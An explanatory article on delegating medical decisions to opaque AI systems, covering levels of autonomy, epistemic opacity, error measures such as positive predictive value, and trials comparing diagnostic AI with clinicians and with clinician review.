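# Delegating Life-and-Death Medical Decisions to AI Systems That Humans Cannot Inspect

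## What does it mean to hand a medical decision to a machine nobody can inspect?

Medical artificial intelligence is software that draws conclusions about patients, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or which drug to give, mostly by applying statistical patterns found in large numbers of past cases. Some newer systems match or outperform clinicians at particular tasks, but neither the clinicians who use them nor the engineers who built them can follow how they reach a particular answer. A hospital that lets such a system make part of a decision has to ask what entitles a doctor or patient to act on a conclusion when nobody can examine the reasoning behind it.

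In early 2025, a man surnamed Fang, from Jiaxing in eastern China, went to a local hospital with a persistent cough. A routine chest CT, which builds cross-sectional images from X-rays, appeared normal, and he went home. The Hangzhou government (2026) reports that the hospital phoned him days later because an AI system had reviewed the same scan and marked a suspicious shadow on his pancreas, an organ the scan was not meant to examine. Further tests confirmed a tumour, and his surgeon credits the AI with saving his life.

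Stories like Fang's leave out the alerts that don't lead to a diagnosis. Doctors at a hospital in Ningbo have run PANDA, a pancreatic cancer detector developed by researchers affiliated with the technology company Alibaba, on CTs ordered for other reasons. According to Wang, in *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China*, PANDA had analysed more than 180,000 scans and issued about 1,400 alerts. Doctors decided that only about 300 needed follow-up, and they found about two dozen pancreatic cancers. A specialist who receives an alert can look at the scan again or order a sharper one, but can't examine the system's reasons to judge whether they are sound.

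### From advice to action

Fang's hospital delegated fairly little to its system, which drew attention to something while people did the rest. A hospital can delegate less than that or much more.

The most limited systems only display data. A dashboard, for example, gathers an intensive-care patient's blood pressure, urine output and laboratory results on one screen and leaves the interpretation to the doctor. Decision support is software that advises a clinician, who makes the decision. In *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022) count dashboards as decision support, along with alerts and recommendations.

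At the next level of delegation, the system flags findings for people to review. In British breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram and still miss about 20% of cancers, according to the University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026). *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes how a commercial system called Mia ran alongside the radiologists in Aberdeen for 10,889 women. The radiologists saw Mia's output only when it suggested recalling a woman they had not recalled, which happened 1,345 times. People reviewed those cases again, recalled 55 of the women, and found 11 cancers.

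A system can also recommend treatment. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that advises on treating pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The patient is 75, has a small clot and has bled from the gut before. The system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the experienced doctor would withhold them and watch the patient closely. This dilemma is ordinary in medicine, and guidelines don't settle it.

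A system is autonomous, rather than only making recommendations, when its output takes effect before any clinician has reviewed the case. Sometimes a clinician reviews it afterwards. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes an AI from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

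In the most autonomous cases, the system acts alone. Another Utah pilot covers "routine, guideline-based prescription renewals", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Under the terms summarized by the law firm Dinsmore in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the system sends prescriptions straight to the pharmacy, and reviewers check only about one in ten. The pilot had not reached that stage when the state's medical board asked for its suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied in April that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. Constantin (2026) reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that in July the board still wanted the pilot halted.

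The word "autonomous" has a wider meaning in official usage. The American Medical Association maintains the codes that American doctors use for billing, and its *CPT Appendix S*, which a panel revised in May 2026, sorts medical software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. The autonomous class has three levels. Level I software only recommends, and a physician must accept or reject each recommendation, so a product can be labelled "autonomous" even though a doctor decides every case. In the sense above, such software is decision support. Level II software must leave a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before it happens. Level III software starts the action itself and continues unless someone intervenes.

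Software that only advises can still determine which patients get a second human opinion. De Vries and colleagues simulated a breast-screening workflow in which the AI replaces the second radiologist whenever it agrees with the first that a woman does not need to come back. No second person looks at those women's mammograms, although a radiologist is still formally in charge.

"Machine agency" is a convenient name for this power, as long as the term implies nothing about consciousness or blame. A system has it to the extent that it can bring about a medical decision without a person choosing it. For example, an implanted defibrillator detects a lethal heart rhythm and delivers a shock that no one chooses. Pozzi and colleagues likewise speak of "disagreement" between doctors and AI while denying that the systems are full-fledged epistemic or moral agents. Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Ethics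 and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*, hold that humans remain the bearers of duty, though some writers fear a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs but no person had enough control or knowledge to be fairly blamed.

The defibrillator also shows that a machine can be autonomous without being opaque, since it acts alone but follows detection rules that an engineer can write down. PANDA is opaque because nobody can write down its rules, even though it only raises alerts.

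### Why nobody can follow the computation

Zhang and Zhang give three reasons why the people who use a medical algorithm may be unable to inspect it. The company may keep it as a trade secret, the users may lack the training to read code, or the learned model may be too complex for any human to understand. Regulators can address secrecy and teachers can train users, but the complexity remains after both. Opacity in the strict sense means this third problem, that humans cannot follow the steps from input to output even when the code and data are available.

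It may seem odd that anyone could hold the complete model and still lack an explanation. A very small neural network shows how. Suppose it takes the brightness of three neighbouring points on a scan, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, each between 0 and 1. Two intermediate units each compute a weighted sum and replace any negative result with zero:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 1.2x_1 - 0.8x_2 + 0.5x_3 - 0.3)$$

$$h_2 = \max(0,\; -0.7x_1 + 1.5x_2 + 0.9x_3 - 0.2)$$

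The network then computes $z = 2h_1 - 3h_2 - 0.2$ and converts it to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula $1/(1+e^{-z})$. It flags the scan if the score is above 0.5. The whole model consists of eleven numbers.

For a patient with brightnesses 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5, the units output 0.51 and 0.13, $z$ is 0.43, and the score is 0.61, so the network flags the scan. A doctor might ask whether the brightness of the third point added to the suspicion. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the score to 0.56, so apparently it counted against suspicion. But for a patient with brightnesses 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5, the same change raises the score from 0.81 to 0.83. For this second patient, the weighted sum inside $h_2$ is negative, so that unit stays at zero and no longer lowers the score when the third point gets brighter. The weight on that point has no fixed medical meaning because its effect depends on everything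 else in the image.

None of the eleven numbers stands for a mass, a duct or a blood vessel either. In a real network, training adjusts the weights until the scores fit past cases, and it does not require the intermediate quantities to match anything in a textbook. Someone with patience can work through this toy example by hand, but a network for reading scans may have millions of weights in many layers, too many for anyone to follow the arithmetic. Zhang and Zhang add that even a full mathematical account would be hard to turn into a medical one, because the model has learned correlations and not causes. Engineers can use a separate method to produce an explanation afterwards, called a post hoc explanation, but it may not match the actual computation.

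The standard philosophical definition of opacity comes from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, in a paper about computer simulation rather than medicine, *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a given time if and only if X does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque to X if and only if X's nature makes knowing all of them impossible. Ordinary opacity depends on the person and the time. A secret algorithm is opaque to the radiologist but transparent to the vendor, and a lawsuit may later make it transparent to both. Disclosure would not remove essential opacity. Humphreys argues for essential opacity on the practical ground that the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group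 to reproduce or understand. It is debatable whether that makes the knowledge impossible "given the nature of X".

Humphreys also leaves room for disagreement about what is relevant. A step in a proof may matter to one mathematician but seem too trivial to mention to another. He notes that people have long asked whether users of scientific instruments must know what happens between input and output to know that the display is accurate. Much of the dispute over medical AI is about the same question. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects to the focus on the agent and argues that some opacity in machine learning does not come from anyone's limitations. If so, greater intelligence or better training would not help a doctor overcome that opacity.

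### Reliance, trust and deference

People who discuss these systems often use the three words interchangeably, which hides what a doctor is doing. Relying on something means acting as if it will work. A nurse who relies on a thermometer may know only that it has been right before.

Trust usually involves more than expecting something to be reliable. Zhang and Zhang, drawing on the philosopher Thomas Simpson, tie it to our dependence on other people's cooperation. A thing can't cooperate, so we can only have "predictive trust" in it, an expectation that it will prove reliable. Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024), in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, reviewed 44 papers and found that some authors call a system trustworthy if it is reliable, while others say the institution that installs it must supply the grounds for relying on it.

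Doctors defer to a system when they accept its conclusion because the system reached it, rather than because they have checked the reasons. The Ningbo doctors rely on PANDA to pick out scans, but they don't defer to it about who has cancer, because they examine the scans themselves and order further tests. A surgeon who operated because of the alert alone would be deferring. An opaque system gives no reasons to check, so a doctor who wants to avoid deferring needs another way to reach the answer, such as a second scan or a biopsy, and for some decisions there isn't one.

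### Counting the errors

If nobody can inspect a machine's reasoning, people have to judge the machine more by its record of right and wrong answers. Three measures summarise most of that record.

- *Sensitivity* is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags.
- *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom it clears.
- *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have the disease.

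Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. If 100 people in a population of 100,000 have a certain cancer, a test with 93% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 93 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 healthy people, which is 999. Only 93 of the 1,092 flagged people, or about 9%, have cancer, even though the test's sensitivity and specificity are both high.

Real figures show the same pattern. In a 2023 study that Wang cites, PANDA identified 93% of the people with pancreatic lesions. In routine use at Ningbo, some 1,400 alerts led to about two dozen cancers being found, or under 2%. The true share may be higher, because the hospital lacked the staff to contact everyone who needed follow-up. The share also depends on which group is counted. In Aberdeen, 11 of the 55 women recalled after the extra review had cancer, a positive predictive value of 20%. Those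 11 cancers amount to 0.8% of the 1,345 mammograms that Mia had flagged for that review, from which human readers decided whom to recall.

### Why medicine is a hard case

A machine's opacity is more troubling in medicine than in many other settings, partly because a missed diagnosis and an unnecessary treatment can both kill. Pozzi and colleagues note that untreated pulmonary embolism has a mortality as high as 30%, and that the drugs used to treat it can cause major bleeding. Setting a system to flag more cases, or fewer, therefore doesn't simply make it more cautious. False alarms from screening tools also do harm. Ajit Goenka, a radiologist at the Mayo Clinic, told Wang that hundreds of people in Ningbo may have faced the terror of a possible pancreatic cancer, and probably invasive tests, only to learn that they were healthy.

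A full count of errors also takes years. De Vries and colleagues could not calculate the true sensitivity of either Mia or the radiologists, because that requires counting the cancers that appear over the next three years in women whom everybody had cleared. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a retrospective study of 50,000 women, had that follow-up. Human arbiters correctly dismissed many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some cancers that were found only between screenings or at the next round. The arbiters had no way to know at the time which of these decisions were wrong.

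Sometimes nobody ever learns the right answer. A biopsy is the gold standard for a lung nodule, but as Zhang and Zhang point out, not every patient with a nodule has one, so the "correct" labels developers use to train and test a system are partly doctors' opinions. A disease may also lack a settled definition. Pierce and colleagues cite a review that found 44 different definitions in use among models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. With treatment, no one can observe how the same patient would have done under a different choice. If the 75-year-old with the small clot takes no blood thinners and lives, nobody learns what the full dose would have done. Zhu Kelei, who leads the Ningbo team, says of the patients the AI found that one can "100% say AI saved their lives," but no one can observe what would have happened to them without the alert.

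Patients encounter these systems through their doctors. Qiu Sijun, a retired bricklayer whose tumour PANDA flagged after a diabetes checkup, agreed to surgery without hesitation when Zhu advised it, and later said he did not understand how the AI worked. He did not need to, because Zhu's team could check the alert against further tests. A patient whose doctor follows a dosing recommendation that no test can confirm is in a weaker position, because the doctor is relying on a calculation that neither of them can follow.

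## Do these systems diagnose better than clinicians?

Judging a system by its record requires knowing how often doctors would have been right about the same patients. Whether the systems do better than doctors depends on what researchers compared. In a large randomized trial of breast screening, radiologists found more cancers when they worked with AI. In several 2026 studies, systems working alone outscored physicians, but these studies used written records and simulated patients, so the answers did not affect anyone's care.

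### Breast screening with AI support

The best evidence comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard double reading by radiologists, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Because random assignment makes the two groups alike apart from chance, a large enough difference in results must come from the method of reading.

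In the trial, as in the workflow simulated for Aberdeen, the AI's output determined which women went without a second reader. The AI also helped the radiologists look for cancer. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial compared two ways of organising radiologists' work and can't show whether the AI is better than a radiologist.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects physicians' diagnoses, reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). Their reading workload fell by 44%. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, the false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

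Finding more cancers at screening is reassuring only if the number diagnosed afterwards does not rise. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, describes this as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so chance could easily account for the difference. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues set out to show only that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse, and they did.

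The two counts together give the sensitivity. With AI, radiologists caught 6.4 of every 7.95 cancers that came to light:

$$\frac{6.4}{6.4+1.55} \approx 80.5\%$$

Sensitivity was 73.8% with standard reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Among women with extremely dense breasts, whose tumours are harder to see, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without it, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

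This calculation counts every cancer found at screening as a success, including any that would never have harmed the woman. Doctors call the detection of such cancers overdiagnosis. The AI group had 1.4 more screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would presumably have surfaced at the next screening or later, or never, and the trial can't yet separate these possibilities. Encouragingly, fewer interval cancers were invasive in the AI group (75, against 89 in the other group), and fewer had reached a more advanced tumour stage (38 against 48). But as Sánchez points out, none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

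Two colonoscopy trials also measured detection but not how many patients later developed or died of bowel cancer. In the first, with 685 patients, software marked possible growths while the doctor examined the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. Most of the gain came from adenomas under 10 mm. In the second trial, with 1,058 patients, the rates were 29.1% with software and 20.3% without. Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease met fixed accuracy targets in a prospective trial, but the trial did not compare it with clinicians.

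### A language model reads emergency records

The studies of systems working alone have weaker designs. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o1, a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and answers in fluent language. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and newer models have since replaced it.

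The most realistic experiment used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and two experienced physicians each read the records as they stood at three moments and listed possible diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them, and when asked to guess the source, they nearly always said they couldn't tell. A list counted as correct if it contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one, even if that was not the first choice.

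| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about nine more patients than the better physician. By admission, when the record held much more information, it was right about two more. The differences were statistically significant only at the first two stages. Two physicians are also a small sample, and at the second stage they differed from each other by 9 percentage points, almost as much as the better one differed from o1. The graders gave the same score only 54% of the time.

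Neither physician met the patients. They had the same text as o1, so they couldn't hear how distressed someone sounded or look at a scan themselves. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency doctors at that point are mostly deciding who needs attention first, what to do immediately and who should be admitted, rather than naming the disease.

The researchers also ran five experiments on written cases, using an earlier version called o1-preview. The widest gap was on questions about managing patients, where the model's median score was 89% and the median for physicians using ordinary references was 34%. The test had only five cases, and the physicians' answers came from an earlier study. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd argues that the 55-point gap "cannot be cleanly attributed to model superiority over physicians". Graders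 awarded points for items on a list of expected answers, which may favour respondents who write down more of them.

### An agent that orders its own tests

A model that reads a finished record skips much of a doctor's work, because someone else has already decided what to ask and which tests to run. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, a system meant to make those decisions itself. MIRA works inside a sealed copy of an electronic record system, where it questions a patient by chat, orders and interprets tests, reaches a diagnosis, prescribes drugs and books operations. The patient is a second AI that answers from a real patient's written history.

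The team ran MIRA on 574 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records that approved researchers can use. All the patients had one of eight conditions. MIRA's diagnosis matched the one recorded at discharge in 88.9% of cases, but its accuracy varied widely by disease. It was right in 146 of 148 appendicitis cases, compared with 72.4% of pneumonia cases.

Physicians then worked through 311 of the same cases, with the same simulated patients and record system. MIRA scored 87.8% on these. Four board-certified physicians scored 78.1%, and a second group of two board-certified physicians and four residents, who are still in training, scored 71.1%. The largest difference was in pancreatitis, where MIRA scored 95.2% and the board-certified physicians scored 78.6%.

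None of these doctors specialized in emergency medicine, which is not a separate specialty in Germany. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in Nature Medicine, lists their fields as internal medicine, radiology, and blood and cancer medicine. They could ask for the findings of a physical examination but couldn't examine anyone.

The board-certified physicians' test orders suggest that the simulation may have changed how they worked. The patients' actual doctors had measured about 36 different things in a typical patient's blood. MIRA ordered 51% of those measurements, and the physicians ordered 28%. German testing habits may differ from those at the hospital that supplied the records, or doctors may be less thorough when using an unfamiliar program with no real patient at risk. If the second explanation is right, the comparison understates what the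 physicians can do.

### Microsoft's step-by-step test

Microsoft's MAI-DxO was tested on harder cases. It is a method for making an existing language model simulate a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, choose questions and tests, and argue over the results.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced both MAI-DxO and the test for it. Microsoft's researchers built the test from 304 difficult cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine. The solver starts with a short summary of a case. Another AI, the gatekeeper, holds the rest of the case and reveals a finding only when the solver asks for it. The researchers also add up the cost of every visit and medical test, so a solver that orders everything has a higher total cost.

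In that first version, MAI-DxO reached 80% accuracy with OpenAI's o3 model, and 85.5% when the researchers set it for maximum accuracy. Physicians averaged 20%. Medical Economics reports that there were 21 of them, from the United States and Britain, and The AI Track's *Microsoft’s MAI-DxO Outperforms Doctors in Diagnosing Complex Cases* notes that they could not consult colleagues or reference materials. Hardly any doctor would face such a case without that help.

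The version that Science published in October 2026 corrected part of this by allowing general physicians to use textbooks and the internet, as Lapid (2026) reports in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*. They still got only 36% of the complex cases right, against 83% for MAI-DxO, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). The study shows a large advantage over general physicians, but it included no specialists, and a general physician would usually refer such patients to a specialist or a team from several specialties.

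A second set of cases, drawn from common emergency visits in MIMIC-IV, partly answers that objection. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that MAI-DxO scored 80% on these cases, and IT之家 reports that its accuracy was 1.7 times that of the physicians. Its work-ups cost between a third and a half as much as the doctors'. These costs are estimates from a simulation, but they are evidence against the suspicion that the system outperforms doctors by ordering excessive tests.

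Much of the improvement came from the underlying models, of which OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best. Microsoft's panel method improved the results further. A hospital that buys such a system and later replaces its model would therefore be changing the part that most affects its accuracy.

### Choosing a treatment

No one can observe how a patient would have fared on a different treatment, so Ferber and colleagues compared MIRA's choices with the care the patients had received and with clinical guidelines. MIRA requested 53.5% of the recorded procedures, compared with 38.3% for the board-certified physicians. Its prescribing followed the guidelines an average of 35 percentage points more often than the physicians' did.

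A physician also checked 468 of MIRA's prescriptions, for 56 patients. The dose was wrong in 11 prescriptions, and the route (such as by mouth or into a vein) was wrong in 15. The physician found no dangerous drug interactions and no prescriptions that ignored an allergy. These error rates are low, but 56 patients are too few to reveal a rare and fatal mistake.

In another experiment, a modified version of MIRA decided whether 80 constructed patients with pneumonia or pulmonary embolism needed to be admitted to hospital. It admitted all 38 who did. Of those who could have gone home, it admitted 6 of the 20 with embolism and 3 of the 22 with pneumonia. Admitting a patient unnecessarily is safer for that patient than wrongly sending them home, but when an emergency department is full, it may leave no room for the next patient.

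Google's AMIE, a system that talks with patients by text, was tested similarly on its treatment plans. The table in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes 100 scenarios in which actors played patients over several visits. Graders judged 95% of AMIE's first-visit plans appropriate, compared with 72% of those by 21 primary care physicians. The physicians had to use a chat window, which is not how most of them see patients. Nature Asia (2026) summarises the broader result more modestly, reporting that AMIE matched physicians in overall management reasoning and beat them on precision and on following guidelines.

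Agreement with a guideline is an imperfect measure of good treatment, and it can't show which treatment is better when the guidelines leave the choice open, as they do for the 75-year-old with the small lung clot. No patient in either study received the treatment the AI had chosen, so nobody knows whether those patients would have lived longer or bled less.

### What a written case leaves out

A clinician has usually done some of the diagnostic work before a case reaches one of these systems. MIRA's simulated patients answered from histories in discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay, when they generally know what was wrong. A doctor who knows that the patient had appendicitis will record that the pain moved to the lower right side and may leave out details that proved irrelevant. Ferber and colleagues concede that real patients hesitate, leave things out and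 contradict themselves more than the simulated ones did. They also checked 933 conversations and found none in which the simulated patient revealed the diagnosis.

Brodeur and colleagues also concede that several of their tests may overstate how well a model would do with messy data, because clinicians had tidied the cases first. Their emergency experiment instead used records as hospital staff had written them, but the staff had already talked to the patients and decided what to record.

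The scores also depend on which patients were included. Experts had diagnosed every published case in Microsoft's first set, every MIRA patient in the main comparison had one of eight diseases, and all 76 patients in Boston were admitted to hospital. An ordinary waiting room also contains people with nothing seriously wrong. The headline scores are therefore closer to sensitivity than to specificity. They measure how often a system identifies the disease of someone known to have one, but give little indication of how often it would give a healthy person a frightening diagnosis. In the pancreatic screening at Ningbo, such false alarms were far more common than correct detections.

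The journal's cases are public, so a system might also have seen them in training and could recall a diagnosis without working it out. Brodeur and colleagues tested for this by comparing cases from before and after the end of o1-preview's training data. The model's lists contained the diagnosis in 79.8% of the older cases and 73.5% of the newer ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain most of the score. For MIRA, overlap with the training data seems improbable because the records are restricted, but the companies don't disclose what they trained on. MIRA's developers suggest treating the results as a possible upper bound.

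The restriction to text is easing. In a study listed in the same Nature Medicine table, a Google system also received skin photographs, electrocardiograms and medical documents from actors in online consultations. Its first three suggestions included the correct diagnosis 80% of the time, compared with 68% for 19 primary care physicians. The system still couldn't press on a patient's abdomen or notice that a patient was struggling to walk.

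The advantage could still hold at the bedside. The emergency experiment in Boston used fairly raw records, and the model's lead was widest when information was scarcest. But a good score before deployment is weak evidence of how a system will affect care afterwards, as hospitals discovered with a sepsis alarm that performed poorly when outside researchers tested it.

### Where clinicians still keep up

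Physicians rarely do clearly better than the AI systems in these studies, but there are quite a few ties, including some on dangerous conditions. Brodeur and colleagues counted how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses, those that could be disastrous to overlook, each respondent listed at triage. The model listed a median of 92% of them, not significantly more than experienced physicians, residents or the older GPT-4.

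On six diagnostic cases that had never been public, o1-preview scored 97% and physicians using ordinary references scored 74%. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists both figures in a table without qualification. The original analysis is less decisive, because its confidence interval runs from a 0.4-point advantage for the physicians to a 40.9-point advantage for the model. The first version of the study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), described the model as superhuman in every experiment. The published paper no longer uses that word and lists the cannot-miss diagnoses and these six cases among its limitations.

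MIRA was no better than board-certified physicians at recognising pancreatic cancer, and only marginally better at recognising lung clots and gallbladder inflammation. The physicians ordered more of the scans that the real patients had received, 61.5% against 55.3%. MIRA scored higher on a combined measure that penalises ordering unnecessary scans more heavily than omitting necessary ones, so which of them chose scans better depends on how the two errors are weighted.

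Two newer benchmarks test for weaknesses that exam questions tend to miss. In SCT-Bench, a system must judge how new, possibly conflicting information should change a doctor's opinion, and its answers are compared with those of an expert panel. According to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a system can score almost perfectly on multiple-choice questions and still do poorly on this benchmark. NOHARM uses 100 real requests from primary care doctors for a specialist's advice. The 31 language models tested made recommendations that could cause severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and a model's scores on general medical tests predicted its safety only moderately well.

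### Newer models and trials with patients

Published comparisons lag behind the technology. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* noted that the models behind MIRA and AMIE were outdated by the time the results appeared. Much of MAI-DxO's gain came from better underlying models, so scores on this kind of test will probably keep rising, and some of the ties above may already be out of date.

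Better scores on the same cases would not show whether patients benefit. Lapid reports that Microsoft's researchers plan to test MAI-DxO next on sorting patients in the emergency waiting room at Beth Israel Deaconess, and *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (Yesil, 2026) also mentions a trial at the Mayo Clinic. Unlike tests of a system alone, those studies will have to account for the clinician, who will usually decide whether to act on the system's answer. In an earlier randomized trial, GPT-4 alone scored far higher than physicians did, yet giving it to the physicians barely improved their scores.

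## Does a clinician's review make the system's decisions better or worse?

A clinician who reviews a system's answers can improve on them only by changing some, and any change may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose the system is right with probability $p$. The clinician corrects a share $c$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $b$ of its right ones. Together they are right with probability

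$$p(1-b) + (1-p)c$$

This is higher than $p$ only if

$$(1-p)c > pb$$

The left side is the gain from corrected errors, and the right side is the loss from spoiled answers. Take a clinician who corrects 40% of the system's errors and spoils only 5% of its right answers. At $p = 0.70$, review raises accuracy to 0.785. At $p = 0.90$, it lowers accuracy to 0.895. Here is the same calculation for 1,000 patients, with a still better system added:

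| System right on its own | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 120 | 35 | 785 |
| 900 | 40 | 45 | 895 |
| 980 | 8 | 49 | 939 |

The clinician is equally skilled in every row. As the system improves, the clinician has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change by mistake. Once the system is right more than about 89% of the time, this clinician's review makes its decisions worse overall.

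A clinician who is less accurate than the system can still improve its decisions, but only by overriding it selectively. A clinician who accepted every answer would be exactly as accurate as the system, while ignoring it would make them as accurate as a doctor working alone. To do better than both, the clinician has to change mostly wrong answers. If the system is opaque, they can judge which answers are wrong only from the patient, the record and further tests.

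The value of $p$ also depends on which outputs people review. Fewer than 2% of the pancreatic alerts at Ningbo led to a cancer diagnosis, so the doctors there had many false alarms to remove and few correct alerts to dismiss by mistake. When a screening system clears someone, it is nearly always right, because few people have the disease. Reviewing everyone it clears could therefore cause more needless recalls than it finds cancers, even if the same doctor reviews alerts and clearances equally well.

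The inequality gives every mistake the same weight, although some are worse than others. In the retrospective breast-screening study, the arbiters removed many false alarms but also missed some cancers. They could therefore make fewer mistakes in total even though the women whose cancers they missed were diagnosed later. Anyone who uses the formula to set policy has to decide how many unnecessary recalls are as bad as one delayed cancer diagnosis.

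### What happened when physicians got GPT-4

Most trials report how well doctors did with AI overall, without separating the AI errors they corrected from the correct AI answers they changed to wrong ones. The best-known, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), gave 50 American physicians an hour in late 2023 to work through up to six unpublished written cases based on real patients. Half the physicians could use GPT-4, an OpenAI model long since replaced by newer ones, along with their usual references, and the other half had only the references.

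Graders awarded points for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group an answer came from. The scores are therefore percentages of the available points, not of patients correctly diagnosed. Clinicians had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%.

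The doctors may never have seen the excellent answers that GPT-4 gave when tested alone, so the study doesn't show that they rejected them. The researchers refined a prompt over several rounds for that test and entered each case with all the questions. The physicians wrote their own prompts, and more than a quarter of them had used such a system once or never. Goh and colleagues suggest that training in prompting might have helped. They also warn against taking the result as support for diagnosis without a physician's oversight, because clinicians had already gathered and summarised the facts of every case.

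*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reused the six cases and the scoring scheme with 70 other physicians. This time a customised version of GPT-4 received the whole case. One group read its analysis before answering. The other answered first, then pasted in the case with their own answers. The system also set out where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis.

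Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% using references only. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either AI-assisted group. Much of the gap in the first trial therefore seems to have come from how the doctors used GPT-4, rather than from a fixed inability to benefit from it. The physicians in the second trial were also more used to generative AI, so the new design may not explain all of the improvement. There was still no sign that the doctors improved on the AI's performance alone.

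In the group that answered first, physicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's analysis. Here the AI was reviewing the doctors, but the same inequality applies. Doctors working alone made enough mistakes that a second opinion helped far more often than it hurt.

That second opinion was not fully independent of the doctor's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received the doctor's answers, but only 3% of the time when it had not, even though the designers had told it to disregard those answers. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should probably get the AI's before showing it the doctor's.

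A doctor can correct an AI system without seeing inside it by checking its claims against the patient's record. In one exchange in the trial, the AI described a patient as having a fever, and a physician pointed out that the recorded temperature was only 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold.

### Faster, but no more accurate

A trial reported in September 2026 tested Prof. Valmed, a language-model system with the CE mark, which allows its sale for medical use in the European Union. Researchers randomly assigned 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to diagnose three difficult published cases with or without the system (MedPage Today, *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?*, 2026). Only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists.

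The software helped the physicians about as much as looking things up did, in less than half the time. Both groups first answered unaided, and Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that about 22% or 23% of their leading diagnoses were right at that stage. This rose to 33.3% with the software and 35.0% without it. The physicians took an average of 94 seconds per case with the software and 206 seconds without it.

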